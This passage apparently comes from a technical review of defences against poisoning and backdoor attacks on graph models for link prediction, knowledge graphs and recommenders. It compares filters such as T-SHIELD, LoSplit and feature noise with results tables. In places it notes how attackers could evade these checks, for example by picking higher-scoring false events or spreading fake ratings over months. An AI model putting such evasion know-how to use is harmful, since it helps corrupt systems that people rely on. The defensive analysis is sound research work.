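A similarity filter also does more harm in link prediction than in node classification. Deleting a genuine edge removes some of the input to either model, but a link predictor also loses a positive training example. Because the filter deletes links between dissimilar nodes, the link predictor may learn that such links don't occur.

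In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on event streams, comparing the nodes' learned vectors instead of their raw features. On Wikipedia, it separated T-SPEAR's false events from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. They say cosine similarity is unsuitable for networks with two kinds of node, such as editors and pages.

This can't explain the results on Bitcoin, where traders rate each other. With 10% random false events, TGN's MRR there fell from 48.3 to 47.6, and adding the filter lowered it further, to 41.5.

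Another filter developed for node classifiers trains a graph autoencoder and removes the nodes it reconstructs worst. A node with only rare words should be hard to reconstruct. But an autoencoder trained on the poisoned graph could also learn the backdoor and then reconstruct the false links well.

### Training on fewer false events

T-SHIELD filters events during training instead of beforehand. TGN already estimates how likely each training event is, and T-SHIELD leaves out events with an estimated probability below a threshold. Early estimates are unreliable, so the threshold starts low and rises along a cosine curve as training proceeds. On Wikipedia it rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so T-SHIELD would keep an event whose estimated probability stayed at 0.7 at first and drop it about 40% of the way through training.

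Some false events get past the filter, so T-SHIELD also discourages sudden changes in a node's vector. It adds a term to the training loss:

L_smooth = −Σ e^(−0.01·Δt) · cos(h(t), h(t − Δt))

h(t) is a node's vector at time t, and Δt is the time since that node's previous event. The sum covers both nodes of every event the filter keeps. The loss falls when a node's vector points in nearly the same direction as at its previous event, and recent events count most.

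The smoothing added little. Across three datasets and three attack sizes, filtering alone raised the attacked model's MRR by an average of 11.0%, compared with 11.2% for filtering with smoothing. One reason may be the time unit. The datasets appear to record time in seconds, and if the formula does too, the weight falls to 0.37 after 100 seconds and to 0.002 after ten minutes. The smoothing term would then affect only nodes with events in very quick succession.

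The table gives the MRR of TGN when T-SPEAR adds 30 false events for every 100 real ones. The low-rank defence approximates the graph with a limited number of broad patterns, and gives an event less weight in training if its link doesn't fit them.

| Dataset | No attack | No defence | Low-rank | Cosine filter | T-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 76.1 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 48.2 | 50.1 | 45.2 | 53.9 |
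| UCI | 44.2 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Bitcoin | 48.3 | 45.2 | 48.2 | 43.2 | 47.2 |

T-SHIELD recovered 79% of the lost MRR on Wikipedia and 42% on MOOC. On UCI and Bitcoin, where the attack had done little damage, the low-rank defence did better.

Lee and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.2% across Wikipedia, MOOC and UCI, which their abstract describes as "up to 11.2%". The largest gain was 27%, on Wikipedia. They report Bitcoin separately, with a gain of 1.9% averaged across T-SPEAR and random false events.

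On UCI, the attacked model with T-SHIELD scored 1.2 points higher than the undefended model did on clean data. Removing T-SPEAR's events can't by itself explain that. T-SHIELD may improve training in some other way, or the difference may partly be chance. Lee and colleagues don't report T-SHIELD's score on an unattacked graph, which would show how the defence affects performance when there is no attack.

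### How many real links a filter deletes

T-SHIELD's ability to recognise T-SPEAR's false events varied widely between datasets, with an AUC of 0.864 on Wikipedia, 0.674 on MOOC and 0.620 on UCI. If the scores of genuine and false events follow two bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUC of 0.864 would have to delete 24% of the genuine events to catch 80% of the false ones. With an AUC of 0.620, it would have to delete 66%.

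This trade-off is much worse when defending against a link backdoor, which needs very few false links. Suppose an attacker adds 27 false links to Cora and a filter detects them as well as T-SHIELD detected T-SPEAR's events on Wikipedia. To catch 22 of them, the filter would also remove about 1,300 of the 5,429 real links. The remaining five false links could still be enough for the single-node attack.

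T-SHIELD's test also favoured the defender, because T-SPEAR adds the events that a surrogate TGN scores lowest and T-SHIELD removes the events that TGN scores lowest. An attacker who knew about the filter could pick events with somewhat higher scores, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. T-SHIELD doesn't depend entirely on this similarity between attack and defence, since it also raised MRR by 5.3% on average when the false events were random.

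Lee and colleagues say that T-SHIELD needs no prior knowledge of the attack, but they chose its thresholds by testing it against T-SPEAR and random events. The final threshold was 0.9 on Wikipedia and 0.1 on Bitcoin. An operator who didn't know whether an attack was under way would have to choose a threshold from that wide range, and 0.9 on the wrong dataset could delete much of the genuine data.

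Once a model has learned to associate a backdoor trigger with a link, it gives the false training links high scores, so this kind of filter keeps them. A filter would have to remove them before the model learns the trigger.

*LoSplit* (Jin and Zhang, 2025) takes this approach for node classifiers. It identifies the label the attacker is promoting, then uses each node's loss early in training to separate poisoned nodes from clean ones. It gives the suspected nodes random labels to break their association with the trigger. It also uses gradient ascent, which adjusts the model's weights to increase the loss, to remove what the model learned from them. Jin and Zhang consider attacks including GTA and Dai, Lin and colleagues' node attack.

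LoSplit would need changes to work on links. The promoted label is trivial to find because it is usually "linked", but half of the training examples normally have that label, so finding it narrows the search much less than when the label is one of seven topics. Besides giving a suspicious pair a random label, the defender would have to delete the false edge from the encoder's input, where it would otherwise keep mixing the two nodes' features.

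### Inspecting the finished model

Sun and colleagues leave defences to future work, but a defender might be able to detect their backdoor with only the trained model and some ordinary data. The attack works by changing the encoder's weights for rare words, and clean training barely alters those weights. A defender could look for rare words with unusually large weights, build a test node from them, and join it to pairs of unlinked papers. If the model then predicts far more links than with a test node made of ordinary words, it probably contains a backdoor.

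Testing one word at a time would be much less sensitive. If the words of a 14-word trigger all contribute equally, one word produces a push only 1/14 as long as the whole trigger does. The part of the link score that grows with the square of the push is then only 1/196 as large, which could easily be too small to distinguish from normal variation between pairs.

The check should find nothing in a model attacked with bridge nodes, because each bridge node has different words. It also can't work on a graph without node features.

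Comparing the model's accuracy with an earlier trusted version's would catch only attacks that noticeably lower accuracy, such as Link-Backdoor on GIC. If an operator doubts the model but trusts the data, retraining is a better option. Retraining should remove a backdoor such as SNT-BA's, but not one caused by false links in the graph.

### Disturbing the trigger at prediction time

Zheng and colleagues tested one defence against Link-Backdoor in 2022. They randomly changed 10% of the injected nodes' features at prediction time. The attack success rate fell by only 8.26 points on average, with falls of 5.46 points on Cora, 7.81 on Citeseer and 3.80 on Pubmed. If the average weights all five graphs equally, the falls on the other two, Cora_ML and CS, averaged about 12 points.

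Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why the defence had so little effect. Random changes miss many of the features the attacker optimised, and do not change the trigger's edges. A new node joined to both ends of the target pair therefore remains a common neighbour, whatever words it contains.

Some of the noise may help the attacker. If a trigger node on Cora has 100 of the 1,433 words, and changing a feature means adding or deleting a word, then changing 10% of its features deletes about 10 of its words and adds about 133 others. The 90 or so original words that remain keep most of the attacker's intended effect. The new words enter the vectors of both target nodes through the same neighbour, so they tend to push both vectors in the same direction.

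The shared-neighbour formula gives a rough size for this. If every original word contributes equally and the noise is orthogonal to the trigger's vector, the term s² becomes

0.81s² + n²

where n is the length of the vector that the added words produce. The original effect shrinks by 19%, but the noise adds a positive amount of its own. A real encoder is less tidy, since the added words may point away from the target nodes' other features and lower the score.

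This test also assumes that the defender knows which nodes are fake, which a real defender would not. Zheng and colleagues added noise only to the injected nodes, but a defender who could identify those nodes could delete them. Without that knowledge, a defender would have to add noise to every node, and the experiment doesn't measure how much that would harm ordinary predictions. The attacker did not adapt to the defence. Adding noise to features also wouldn't protect DeepWalk or node2vec, which don't use them.

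Chen and colleagues report that Dyn-Backdoor still had a success rate above 90% against "a possible defense". The main text of the 2021 preprint doesn't describe the defence or give separate results for each model, so this is weak evidence that the attack resists defences in general. The average success rate also can't be above 90% in every case unless the defence helped the attacker, because Dyn-Backdoor averaged only 87.1% when hiding links on Radoslaw without any defence.

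Dyn-Backdoor would also be hard to filter because its attacker can delete links as well as add them. A filter that removes suspicious links can't restore deleted ones. An operator would need an independent record of earlier snapshots to find the missing links.

Deleting the trigger's edges at prediction time should work better than changing its features. For example, the operator could remove each common neighbour of a pair in turn, recalculate the link's score each time, and withhold the prediction if a single node accounts for most of the score.

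Many genuine links would look the same, because an honest neighbour with the same features and number of edges as an attacker's node changes the score by the same amount. The operator can't tell the two apart from the score alone and would need other information, such as the account's age. Ignoring all accounts younger than a month would delay an attacker, but it would make predictions worse for new users and wouldn't stop an attacker who had created fake accounts well in advance.

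### Checking facts and accounts

A knowledge graph's owner can discard facts that look implausible before training on them. Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a filter of this kind against the Scorpius attack, and it worked well only at its strictest setting, which also removed many real links. Scorpius was already partly adapted to such defences because it favours false links that the embedding scores as plausible.

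Simpler checks should stop only some attacks. A rule that allows each relation only between suitable types of entity would reject many of CRIAGE's additions but not ROAR's. The reversed facts in the symmetry attack would usually pass too, because a statement like "Bob is affiliated with Karl" is ordinary and only outside evidence could show that it is false.

An owner who builds a graph from documents could instead require two independent sources for each link. Scorpius relied on a single abstract, so the attacker would need to publish at least one more. This rule would also remove genuine findings reported in only one paper, and findings about rare or new drugs would probably be affected most.

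The most obvious sign of Fang and colleagues' fake users in a recommender is a sudden rise in the popularity of the item they promote. A check for such rises should detect this, but it would also flag an item that suddenly became popular with real users, and an attacker could spread the ratings over several months to avoid detection.

SNT-BA's single fake user may have an unusually long vector, so an operator could look for it by comparing vector lengths with those of ordinary users. Its number of interactions would not stand out. The attacker could try to evade this length check by limiting the vector's length during training and making the rest of the model more sensitive to that vector. Since SNT-BA requires control of training, the attacker might also be able to switch the check off.
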